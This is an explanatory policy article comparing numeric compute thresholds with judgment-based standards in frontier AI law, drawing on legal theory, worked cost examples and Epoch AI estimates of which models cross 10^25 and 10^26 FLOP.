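# Bright-Line Quantitative Triggers versus Judgment-Based Standards in AI Governance

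## What is the difference between a numeric trigger and a judgment-based standard?

A numeric trigger is a number written into law, most often an amount of computing power, and every company past that number has certain duties. A judgment-based standard uses a word like "dangerous" or "reasonable" and leaves a regulator, a court or the company itself to decide what the word covers in a given case. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards, and they were discussing it long before AI. Legislators now face it when they regulate advanced AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable AI models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the European Union has its AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals under consideration in Congress in December 2026.

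Traffic law has examples of both. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Drivers know in advance what it allows and can check their speed against it, and the police can enforce it with a camera. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed", which is a standard. What counts as reasonable depends on the fog, the traffic and perhaps the state of the tyres, and the person who decides, such as a magistrate, usually does so after the drive.

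The core difference between rules and standards is when their content is decided. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) defined rules as legal norms whose content is set before people act, and standards as those whose content is set afterwards. On this view, applying a rule only requires finding a fact, such as whether a car was going over 70. A standard names a value, such as safety or reasonableness, and leaves its content open until somebody judges a case.

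A law's level of detail does not determine whether it is a rule or a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats precision and timing as separate questions. A tax code with hundreds of pages of rates and exemptions is made up of rules, and a single speed limit is also a rule. A court applying a standard can consider two circumstances or twenty.

A norm can contain a number and still require judgment to apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Someone has to estimate that chance, and two competent engineers might disagree about it. Koessler and colleagues think such risk estimates are still highly unreliable for AI. A bright line therefore needs a quantity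 that people can measure, which is a large part of why AI law has settled on computing power.

It is less clear who decides what a standard requires. In Kaplow's account, an adjudicator decides after the event. Schuett and colleagues, who write more about regulators than courts and call standards "principles", start with the company. It interprets the principle and acts on that interpretation, and the regulator then checks whether the conduct complies. The accounts are compatible, since a driver has to choose a speed before a magistrate can judge it. But the difference in emphasis matters for AI because a developer usually knows much more about its model than an official does. Schuett and colleagues also describe a spectrum between principles and rules. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is near the principles end. A requirement to test every system for dangerous capabilities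 using a named protocol is near the rules end, and a requirement to test for them using whatever method the developer thinks best is somewhere in between.

Because a rule fixes its content early, it gets some cases wrong. A driver doing 75 on an empty, dry motorway at dawn breaks the law and endangers hardly anyone. Lawyers call this over-inclusion: the rule covers a case that its purpose does not reach. A driver doing 65 in thick fog obeys the limit and may kill someone, which is under-inclusion. (British law has an answer to the driver in the fog, a separate offence of driving without due care and attention. Motorists there live under a rule and a standard at once.)

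### Training compute, frontier models and capability assessments

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which computers tune using an enormous body of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in that tuning. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a step such as one addition or one multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a particular amount of training compute. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

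Developers can estimate the figure fairly well before training. A common rule of thumb is to count six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line and below the American one.

FLOP is a total number of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, for example, discusses the EU threshold as if it counted operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Some proposals for international agreements limit both the total and the rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which collects such proposals, lists four that would prohibit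 training above a certain total. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A numeric rule is certain once somebody has chosen the number, but choosing it takes a lot of judgment.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition is difficult to apply mainly because the models it covers keep changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight examples as of March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3. Sexton's May 2026 list has seven models, none of which were among those eight. Definitions from outside the law are designed to change with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, includes general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

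California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines a numeric trigger with descriptive criteria. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model under the law must be designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The number of operations probably determines whether a model qualifies in nearly every case. Because that threshold is fixed, a model that qualified in 2025 will still be a frontier model under California law in 2035, however ordinary it has become, unless the definition is amended.

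Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk. A capability assessment directly judges what a model can do and how dangerous that is, based on tests and experts' interpretation of them. For example, testers might ask whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

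Under Kaplow's definition, a capability threshold usually works as a standard, because assessors decide most of its content when they judge whether a model has met it. The company writes the threshold down before the test, as with a rule, but whether a model has reached "meaningful help to a novice" is seldom a plain fact like a FLOP count. A capability threshold that named a particular test and a passing score would be a rule.

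### Whom the law covers and what it asks of them

Every AI law has a trigger, which is the condition that brings a model or a developer under the law, and a duty, which is what the developer must then do. Bommasani and Singer's group describe the design problem as determining "which entities must comply with which obligations". A legislature can write each part as a rule or as a standard, and its choice for the trigger does not bind its choice for the duty, so there are four possible combinations.

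| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** (whom the law covers) | California's SB 53 applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations | The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute line because of its capabilities |
| **Duty** (what they must do) | SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident | A developer must take reasonable care to prevent harm |

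A numeric trigger can count things other than compute. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's performance, and its impact once people use it. In other fields, the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and US law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. As Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 combines two numbers, applying its strictest requirements only to frontier model developers with $500 million or more in revenue.

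Designation is a regulator's decision that a named model or company falls under a regime. It makes the trigger a judgment-based standard, because the developer cannot be sure whether it is covered until the regulator has looked at the model. The EU has this power in addition to a numeric threshold. According to Sexton, the California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent.

A developer has to know that a law applies before it can comply, so it must be able to assess a trigger before the resulting duty begins. Governments might want some duties to begin before training. Schuett and colleagues observe that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it would make little sense for a law to impose such duties only for models with a certain dangerous capability, because nobody would yet know which models those were. Developers can at least forecast a model's training compute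 at that stage.

Among duties, a deadline in days is a clear rule, and reasonable care is the classic standard. A duty of care is a legal duty to take the precautions a reasonable person in the same position would take. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps.

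Few provisions are purely numeric or purely judgment-based. The 15-day deadline in SB 53 is a rule, but someone must first decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, then gives their providers an open-ended duty to "assess and mitigate" those risks. People who argue about "thresholds versus judgment" often conflate two separate questions: whether the threshold is too crude a way to find dangerous models, and how precise the duties should be.

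On the common view, numeric triggers are predictable and easy to apply, because a developer can check its own position and an official needs little expertise to enforce them. But developers can game a number. Aspen Digital raises the possibility that the EU threshold will simply encourage them to optimise models to fall below it. Numbers also become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report, warns that discrete quantitative thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". Judgment-based standards, on the same view, follow the purpose of the law, because an official can ask directly whether a model is dangerous or a precaution was adequate. But two officials may reach different answers on the same facts, and the companies they oversee may influence those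 answers over time, a process known as regulatory capture.

Most people who write about AI policy accept some version of this, often without much evidence for each part. Any part could be wrong, or right only under certain conditions, so the discussion below tests them one at a time.

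## When does legal theory favour a rule over a standard?

Working out what a legal norm requires in practice takes time and money. A lawmaker can do this work in advance by writing a rule, or write a standard and leave the work to those who later obey or apply it. Economists of law tend to favour a rule when the same question will come up many times, and a standard when it will come up rarely or look different each time. Other legal theorists care more about the cases a rule gets wrong, or about who gains power under each form, and they do not always reach the same answer.

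### What each form costs

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the precision of a law as a choice lawmakers could make by comparing costs and benefits. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) adapted this scheme to the norms that government agencies write. In Diver's account, precision affects how many people comply, how many cases the norm classifies wrongly, and how much it costs to make and to apply. Because the cost of making a norm includes bargaining among the people who must agree on it, as well as research, Diver expected legislatures and multi-member commissions to prefer open-ended wording. For example, legislators who would argue for months over whether to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations may all vote to require "reasonable" precautions.

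Most later writers use the version of this approach in Kaplow's 1992 article. He first argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the lawmaker has to study the activity and decide what people may do before any case comes up. The drafters of a standard can just write "reasonable care".

People can look up what a rule requires of them, or pay a lawyer a little to do it. Under a standard, they have to predict what a court or regulator will decide, which costs more and leaves them less sure. Kaplow argues that people are also more likely to comply with a norm when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do.

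Finally, a court applying a standard has to decide what the standard requires as well as find the facts, and if a hundred cases raise the same question, the lawyers in each may repeat the same work.

Legal theory favours a rule when the same kind of case recurs often. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but less to learn and apply. The lawmaker writes it once, while people must learn and apply it in case after case, so the extra initial work is worthwhile if the rule will be used often enough. If an activity is common but every instance is different, a rulemaker could put a great deal of effort into settling situations that never arise.

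### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature wants to decide which AI models need extra safeguards. A rule would cost $6 million to write, mostly for research, and $10,000 per model to apply. A standard would cost $1 million to write and $260,000 per model, since experts would have to test each model and argue about the results. The rule costs $5 million more to write but saves $250,000 per model, so the total costs are equal at 5,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 20 models, and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

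That calculation does not include the cost of errors. If the rule misclassifies more models than the standard does, and the extra errors cost an average of $100,000 per model, counting both needless safeguards on harmless models and missing safeguards on dangerous ones, the saving per model drops to $150,000. The break-even point then rises to about 33 models.

| Number of models | Rule, ignoring errors | Rule, with extra errors | Standard |
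|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.1m | $7.1m | $3.6m |
| 20 | $6.2m | $8.2m | $6.2m |
| 34 | $6.3m | $9.7m | $9.8m |
| 50 | $6.5m | $11.5m | $14.0m |

Both break-even points assume that the rule lasts. If the technology changes so fast that legislators have to rewrite the rule every two years at full cost, they pay for it five times in a decade, for a total of $30 million, compared with $1 million for the standard. With the same extra errors, the rule would have to cover about 193 models over the decade to break even, or 19 a year, compared with three or four a year for a rule that lasted the whole decade.

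Cheap updates greatly reduce the number of models a rule must cover to break even. If each revision after the original version costs $1 million, the writing costs total $10 million over the decade, and the rule breaks even at 60 models, or six a year. Legislators could also leave an outdated rule alone, which saves the money but lets the errors grow. Once the rule's extra errors cost more than $250,000 per model, it loses money on every model it covers.

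### The cases a rule gets wrong

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why such errors come with any rule. A restaurant puts up a "no dogs" sign to spare its customers annoyance, on the generalisation that dogs are annoying. The sign excludes an elderly labrador that would sleep under a table, but not a shrieking parrot. A waiter who admits the labrador because it will cause no trouble serves the sign's purpose but is no longer following the rule. For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that people follow even where its purpose calls for a different result. Better drafting can reduce the errors, but a norm that people set aside whenever it produced a bad result would not be a rule.

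Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. He thinks lawyers overstate the problem with rules because they tend to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. The restaurant could write a longer sign that also bans parrots and makes exceptions for guide dogs and sleeping dogs. In principle, a rule can draw every distinction that a careful judge would draw later.

Diver uses the example of airline pilots to show the trade-offs. When he wrote, in 1983, US aviation rules barred pilots from flying commercial airliners once they reached 60. (Congress has since raised the limit to 65.) Diver compares this rule with two alternatives. One bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other uses tables to list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. He judges all three on whether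 the words have a settled meaning (transparency), whether people can apply them without much effort (accessibility), and whether they produce the results the lawmaker wanted (congruence). The age limit is very clear but grounds many safe pilots. "Unreasonable risk" matches the lawmaker's purpose, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may be both clear and accurate, but they are cumbersome to use.

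Combining the two approaches has limited benefits. Diver considers adding a list of factors to the "unreasonable risk" standard, such as age, alertness and skill, but concludes that it would add little clarity unless the law also weighted them. He also considers exempting especially fit pilots from the age limit. A test such as pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes would be clear, but it has little to do with flying a plane. Drafters of AI laws can similarly choose a compute threshold, a phrase such as "unreasonable risk of catastrophe", or a long table of compute, data and test scores.

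Standards produce errors too, because people misapply them. In Diver's words, making a norm more transparent may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". The $100,000 in the worked example is therefore a difference between two error costs, and it could be negative. If expert assessors made so many mistakes that their errors cost $100,000 more per model than the rule's, the break-even point would fall to about 14 models. Diver sketches an experiment that could measure this, in which a sample of people decide hypothetical cases and researchers record how often they agree with each other and with the lawmaker, and how long they take. He thought these measures would be expensive and only rough, but researchers have begun to collect evidence on the same questions for people who assess AI models.

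Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, stressed that lawmakers write a rule using what they know at the time, so it serves its purpose less well as circumstances change. He also objected to treating the choice as one between a rigid rule and open discretion. Presumptions, lists of factors, guidelines and rules with built-in excuses fall between the two, and he thought lawmakers should consider these before settling for either extreme.

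### Predictability and power

*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) traces to the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering the claims that rules give people certainty and that they stop officials from deciding cases on improper grounds, such as political bias or a bribe. Certainty encourages investment, since a company that knows in advance what the state will do need not fear that a surprise ruling will ruin it.

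But a clear line also helps people who want to do as much harm as the law permits. Kennedy describes the "bad man" of legal theory, who learns exactly where the line is and goes right up to it. An AI developer would be doing this if it stopped a training run just short of 10^26 operations to avoid a safety law, though a legislature can write provisions against that. Under a standard, nobody knows exactly where the line is, so a cautious company stays well away from it.

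Kennedy gives three replies in defence of rules. First, uncertainty discourages good conduct along with bad, so a vague AI law might deter a company from releasing a safe model. Second, a frightening but vague threat can be a "paper tiger". If people doubt that the state will ever punish them, a mild but certain penalty may deter them more. Third, clear rules put potential victims on notice, so buyers who know that the law will not rescue them inspect goods more carefully. The third reply seems weak for AI, because the public has no practical way to inspect a model for catastrophic risks.

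Schlag (1985) observed in *Rules and Standards* that lawyers meet each argument for a rule with a matching argument for a standard, such as flexibility in answer to certainty, and that the arguments themselves give a court no basis for choosing. He begins with a dispute about level crossings. In 1927 Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise be sure the track was clear had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later Justice Cardozo, writing for the same court, asked only for reasonable caution, because getting out could be useless or even dangerous if a train arrived while the driver was climbing back in. Schlag's criticism is fair to make of much writing on the subject, including a good deal about AI. Kaplow's model partly answers it by identifying facts that would tip the balance, such as the number of cases, though the consequences of errors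 are much harder to find out.

A rule also leaves most of the power with the people who write the norm, while a standard passes much of it to whoever applies the norm. Kennedy imagines a lawmaker who wants to ban one kind of conduct but allow a similar kind. Officials who dislike both can use the discretion in a standard to ban both, "smuggling in" a policy that the lawmaker rejected. Suppose a legislature wanted to stop companies from releasing models that help people build biological weapons, but had decided not to restrict the free publication of model weights. If it banned releases that pose an "unreasonable risk", an official who opposed free publication could find such a risk in every case. Schauer makes the related point that a rule prevents a wise official from improving on it, a loss people accept because the same rule restrains a foolish one.

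Kennedy worries about the advantage that rules give to people with good lawyers. Dealers on a commodity exchange can master very precise legal forms, while a poor consumer may not know that a contract has to be in writing. Sunstein adds that a strict rule can lead officials to use discretion in hidden ways. A prosecutor who finds a fixed sentence too harsh can charge a lesser offence without having to give reasons.

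Advisers to the US government have mostly favoured precision. In the 1970s the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, repeatedly recommended that agencies put their policies into definite form. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission to do so "to the maximum feasible extent". Diver was more cautious, writing that generalisations about the best degree of precision are "inherently suspect" because the right degree depends on who writes, enforces and has to obey each norm.

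### What the theory implies for frontier AI

Frontier AI has few cases, which favours a standard. None of the seven models on Sexton's list appeared on the one that Bommasani and Singer's group drew up fourteen months earlier. Neither list was complete, but together they suggest at least six new models a year. Under the invented costs above, that is far too few to justify a rule that legislators rewrite at full cost every two years, but just about enough to justify one with cheap updates. Real costs could be very different, but with so few cases, the cost of keeping a rule current could easily determine whether a rule is better than a standard.

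High stakes mostly favour a standard as well. Diver expected flexible or intricate norms where mistakes are very serious, and gave the death penalty as an example. He also noted that agencies use vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct. A licensing decision, such as whether a new bank may open, is rare and complicated, and the official has to predict how the applicant will behave. Deciding whether a company may release a powerful model would be similar. In the worked example, if a rule carried an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a model that later did $250 million of damage, the expected loss would be $250,000 per model, enough to cancel the rule's entire advantage from lower administrative costs.

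This assumes that the people applying the standard would catch the dangerous model. If they would miss it as often as a numerical threshold would, the high stakes are no reason to prefer their judgment. Diver also thought that clear norms were especially important for harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals, because clarity helps enforcement and makes evasion less attractive. A developer can fairly easily hide a worrying test result or an internal incident, which supports fixed reporting duties with deadlines, even if the duty to make the model safe stays open-ended.

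Rapid technological change makes both rules and standards more expensive. It is usually the main argument against numbers in AI law, and it has some force because numerical rules are expensive to rewrite. Standards become harder to predict because companies can infer less from a regulator's past decisions when each generation of models differs from the one before. A ruling that certain safeguards were reasonable in 2025 may be of little use to a developer in 2027, who then has to pay for a new prediction. Kaplow's comparison therefore depends on whether it is cheaper to revise a rule periodically or to work out what a standard requires for each new model.

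The leading AI companies resemble Kennedy's commodity dealers more than his consumers. They can afford to learn any rule, so a precise one would not catch them by surprise. They are also well placed to operate just inside its limits. Under a standard, they can pay for good predictions of what a regulator will accept, while a university laboratory or small start-up often cannot.

Those smaller developers matter because they have to find out whether an AI law covers them, even if it does not. Only the companies it covers, of which there may be a dozen, have to work out what its duties require. A start-up that has used 10^23 operations can check a 10^26 threshold in a minute. If the law instead covered any model that "poses a serious risk", the start-up might need to commission tests or legal advice, and so might hundreds of others, though developers of plainly harmless software probably would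 not. On Kaplow's reasoning, this gives a legislature reason to use a rule for the trigger even where it would choose a standard for the duty. The case is weaker if compute is a poor measure of danger, because the rule would then cover the wrong models.

### Do rules and standards converge?

Some lawyers doubt that the choice matters much in the long run, because the two forms become more alike with use. Schauer, who had defended rules as a distinct way of making decisions, made this argument in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003).

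Rules gather exceptions because people whom a rule treats unfairly ask for relief, and officials and judges find it hard to refuse them. Diver cites a federal court that ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for waivers from its rules on "clear channel" radio stations, because a rigid system without a waiver procedure raised legal difficulties. He points out that handling these requests uses up many of the resources a rule was meant to save. In the worked example, suppose the developers of half the models above the line ask for an exemption, and each request costs as much to judge as a case under the standard. The average cost of applying the rule then rises from $10,000 to $140,000 per model, and the break-even point, leaving errors aside, moves from 20 models to about 42.

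Meanwhile, standards become more like rules as courts apply them. When a court decides that a particular precaution was reasonable, it creates a small rule for similar cases, and later companies can rely on that decision without paying to settle the question again. Regulators can speed up this shift by publishing guidance, and some AI policy proposals plan for it from the start. The shift could remove the case for adopting a rule. In the version of the example where the rule costs $110,000 per model, including its extra errors, the standard might cost $260,000 for each of the first ten models before precedent brings it down to $110,000 as well. The rule would then recover only $1.5 million of its $5 million disadvantage, and later models would not reduce the rest because each would cost the same under either approach.

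The initial choice between a rule and a standard still matters, because standards harden into rules only through decisions in particular cases. Kennedy notes that rulings under a standard can be so specific to their facts that they have little value as precedent, and frontier AI produces few cases. Companies and regulators will probably settle many disputes privately, without a published ruling. A legislature that chooses a standard for AI may therefore wait a long time for courts to clarify it.

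Rules and standards also seldom converge completely. A speed limit with an exception for ambulances in an emergency is still very different from an instruction to drive reasonably, because the exception never applies to most drivers.

The starting point also determines who has to act when the facts are unclear. If a law sets a compute threshold and allows waivers, a developer above it has to comply until it persuades an official to exempt it. If the law leaves coverage to a regulator's judgment, the regulator has to justify covering the developer before the developer has any obligations. An understaffed agency with ambiguous test results may never make either decision, so the developer would stay covered under the threshold but not under the standard.

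## How well does a training-compute number pick out dangerous models?

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are the ones that need watching. Like a medical screening test, it flags some harmless cases and misses some dangerous ones. Doctors can check a screening test against later diagnoses, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI models to check a threshold against. Most of the evidence is therefore about whether training compute identifies the most capable models. There is less evidence on how capability relates to danger.

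### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute has practical advantages that few other measures share. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that companies plan large training runs carefully because they cost millions of dollars, so they know in advance, for their own reasons, how much compute a run will use. A cloud provider can also tell roughly how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or its data, which gives regulators a way to check a developer's claim. A run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

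Heim also argues that compute is hard to game. A developer could make a model score badly on a particular test without reducing its abilities, but cutting compute while keeping the same design and training method makes the model worse.

Compute roughly tracks capability too. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, describe the "scaling laws" behind this, under which a model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests mark answers as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing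 result is often the one that matters. Either way, nobody can extend a scaling law to find the number of operations at which a model becomes able to help build a weapon.

The Biden administration did not derive its threshold of 10^26 operations from such a calculation. It set the threshold in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and in April 2024 Heim knew of no public model that had reached it. The threshold was just beyond what developers had built, so no one could have studied the dangers of a model at that level.

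### How many models cross the line?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models, has identified 33 trained with at least 10^25 operations. Even the lower European threshold is therefore very effective at ruling models out.

To find the 33 models, Epoch searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Where a developer had published the model's size and data, or its hardware and training time, Epoch calculated compute from those. For many others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it lists 22 more models that could be above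 or below the threshold. Developers can easily measure their own compute, but outsiders often can't, so a law that relies on the number also needs developers to report it.

Some of the 33 models seem to be included unnecessarily. The original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, reach the European threshold, but few people would now count them among the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

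The list stops at models from mid-2025, and for later years there are only projections. In August 2026 Maldonado wrote that Epoch expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado reports the figures accurately, but they come from a May 2025 projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would spread out below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and drew a projected number of models from that distribution.

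| By the start of | Models above 10^26, median | Slow and fast scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Investment in the largest computing cluster stalls at $30 billion in the slow scenario and reaches about $1 trillion by 2030 in the fast one.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European line by the end of 2028. This is not a fully independent check, because it also uses Epoch's data. Epoch's counts include only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise significant. They also treat models built on the same training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as a single model. A regulator that counted each release separately would have a longer list.

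On the other hand, the early part of the projection may be too high. In Epoch's list, only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is clearly above the American line. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, although frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year. Either growth slowed or companies stopped disclosing enough to estimate it, and the public record does not show which.

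Whether a count of 200 models is a problem depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to cover only the few frontier models, as Maldonado assumes, 200 is far too many. If it is meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, 200 may not be too many. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025, because algorithms will have improved, and it could deserve scrutiny even if hundreds of others resemble it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from autumn 2024, leaves open whether they should eventually rise to stay at the frontier or fall to cover smaller models that gain dangerous abilities. Until legislators decide what the law is for, they cannot tell which models it covers by mistake.

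### Which capable models fall below it?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised for policymakers. Cohere sells AI models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The paper argues that better data, better architectures and later fine-tuning can raise capability without more training compute. It adds that risk also depends on things compute does not measure, such as a model's training data, its safety training and where people use it.

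Cohere's evidence on capability was weaker than its argument. It points out that Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, and that its own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. But these comparisons are based on parameter counts, not training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion. The smaller models were also newer, so the comparisons mostly show that methods improve over time, and none of the four is on Epoch's list of models above 10^25. Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was right for 10^26, but by Epoch's estimates GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus had all passed 10^25 by then.

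What has happened since is more damaging to the thresholds than anything Cohere could cite at the time.

GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities when OpenAI released it in August 2025. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, though it performed better at tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training, which follows the main training run. Epoch roughly estimates that teaching a model to reason step by step during post-training can cut the compute needed for the main run about tenfold at the same performance.

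Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, the top-scoring model in August 2025, was below the American line of 10^26. But Epoch's researchers also think GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest that GPT-4.5 was well above the line, so GPT-5 could have been on either side. OpenAI will know, but it is awkward for a supposedly bright line that well-informed outsiders could not tell whether the leading model had crossed it.

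Training compute is easier to estimate for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their developers publish more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 3% below the European line and about a tenth of the American one. DeepSeek's researchers say that V4-Pro beats GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests and is about three to six months behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a smaller model, released later that year, matches V4-Pro's knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training, with about a quarter of the active parameters. The same rule gives at most 4.3 × 10^24 operations for the smaller model, less than half of V4-Pro's total.

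| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25, possibly much more | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-5 (2025) | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Borderline | No |
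| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | up to 4.3 × 10^24 before post-training | Probably not | No |

V4-Pro is a borderline case because of how the EU counts training compute. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and that most estimates include only the final main run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by other models). Those steps could easily add the 3% that V4-Pro needs to reach the threshold.

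One reason for caution about the DeepSeek results is that V4.1-Flash, as the company's researchers acknowledge, still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Helping with a biological weapon would probably be such a task, so a model can match the largest models on everyday coding while remaining behind on the abilities that safety laws are mainly meant to address.

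Several techniques can produce capable models below a compute threshold. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, which has several models above the European threshold, cite the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Policies usually count only the compute used to train the student. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch estimates at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

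Other gains come after the main training run. OpenAI's o1 was probably a version of GPT-4o with extra reasoning training that used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's main run. It could also spend longer working on each answer. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. A count of training operations includes the small extra run, but not the compute used to answer questions or the effect of tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, which can make the same model much more useful.

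The reasoning gains that a compute threshold misses may have been partly a one-off. Reasoning training used so little compute at first that companies could increase it about tenfold every few months without greatly changing the total. Epoch's researchers expected this to end within about a year of September 2025, after which further gains would again need much larger totals. They also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-6 Astra led their capability index in September 2026, but outsiders cannot confirm the prediction without a public compute figure for the model.

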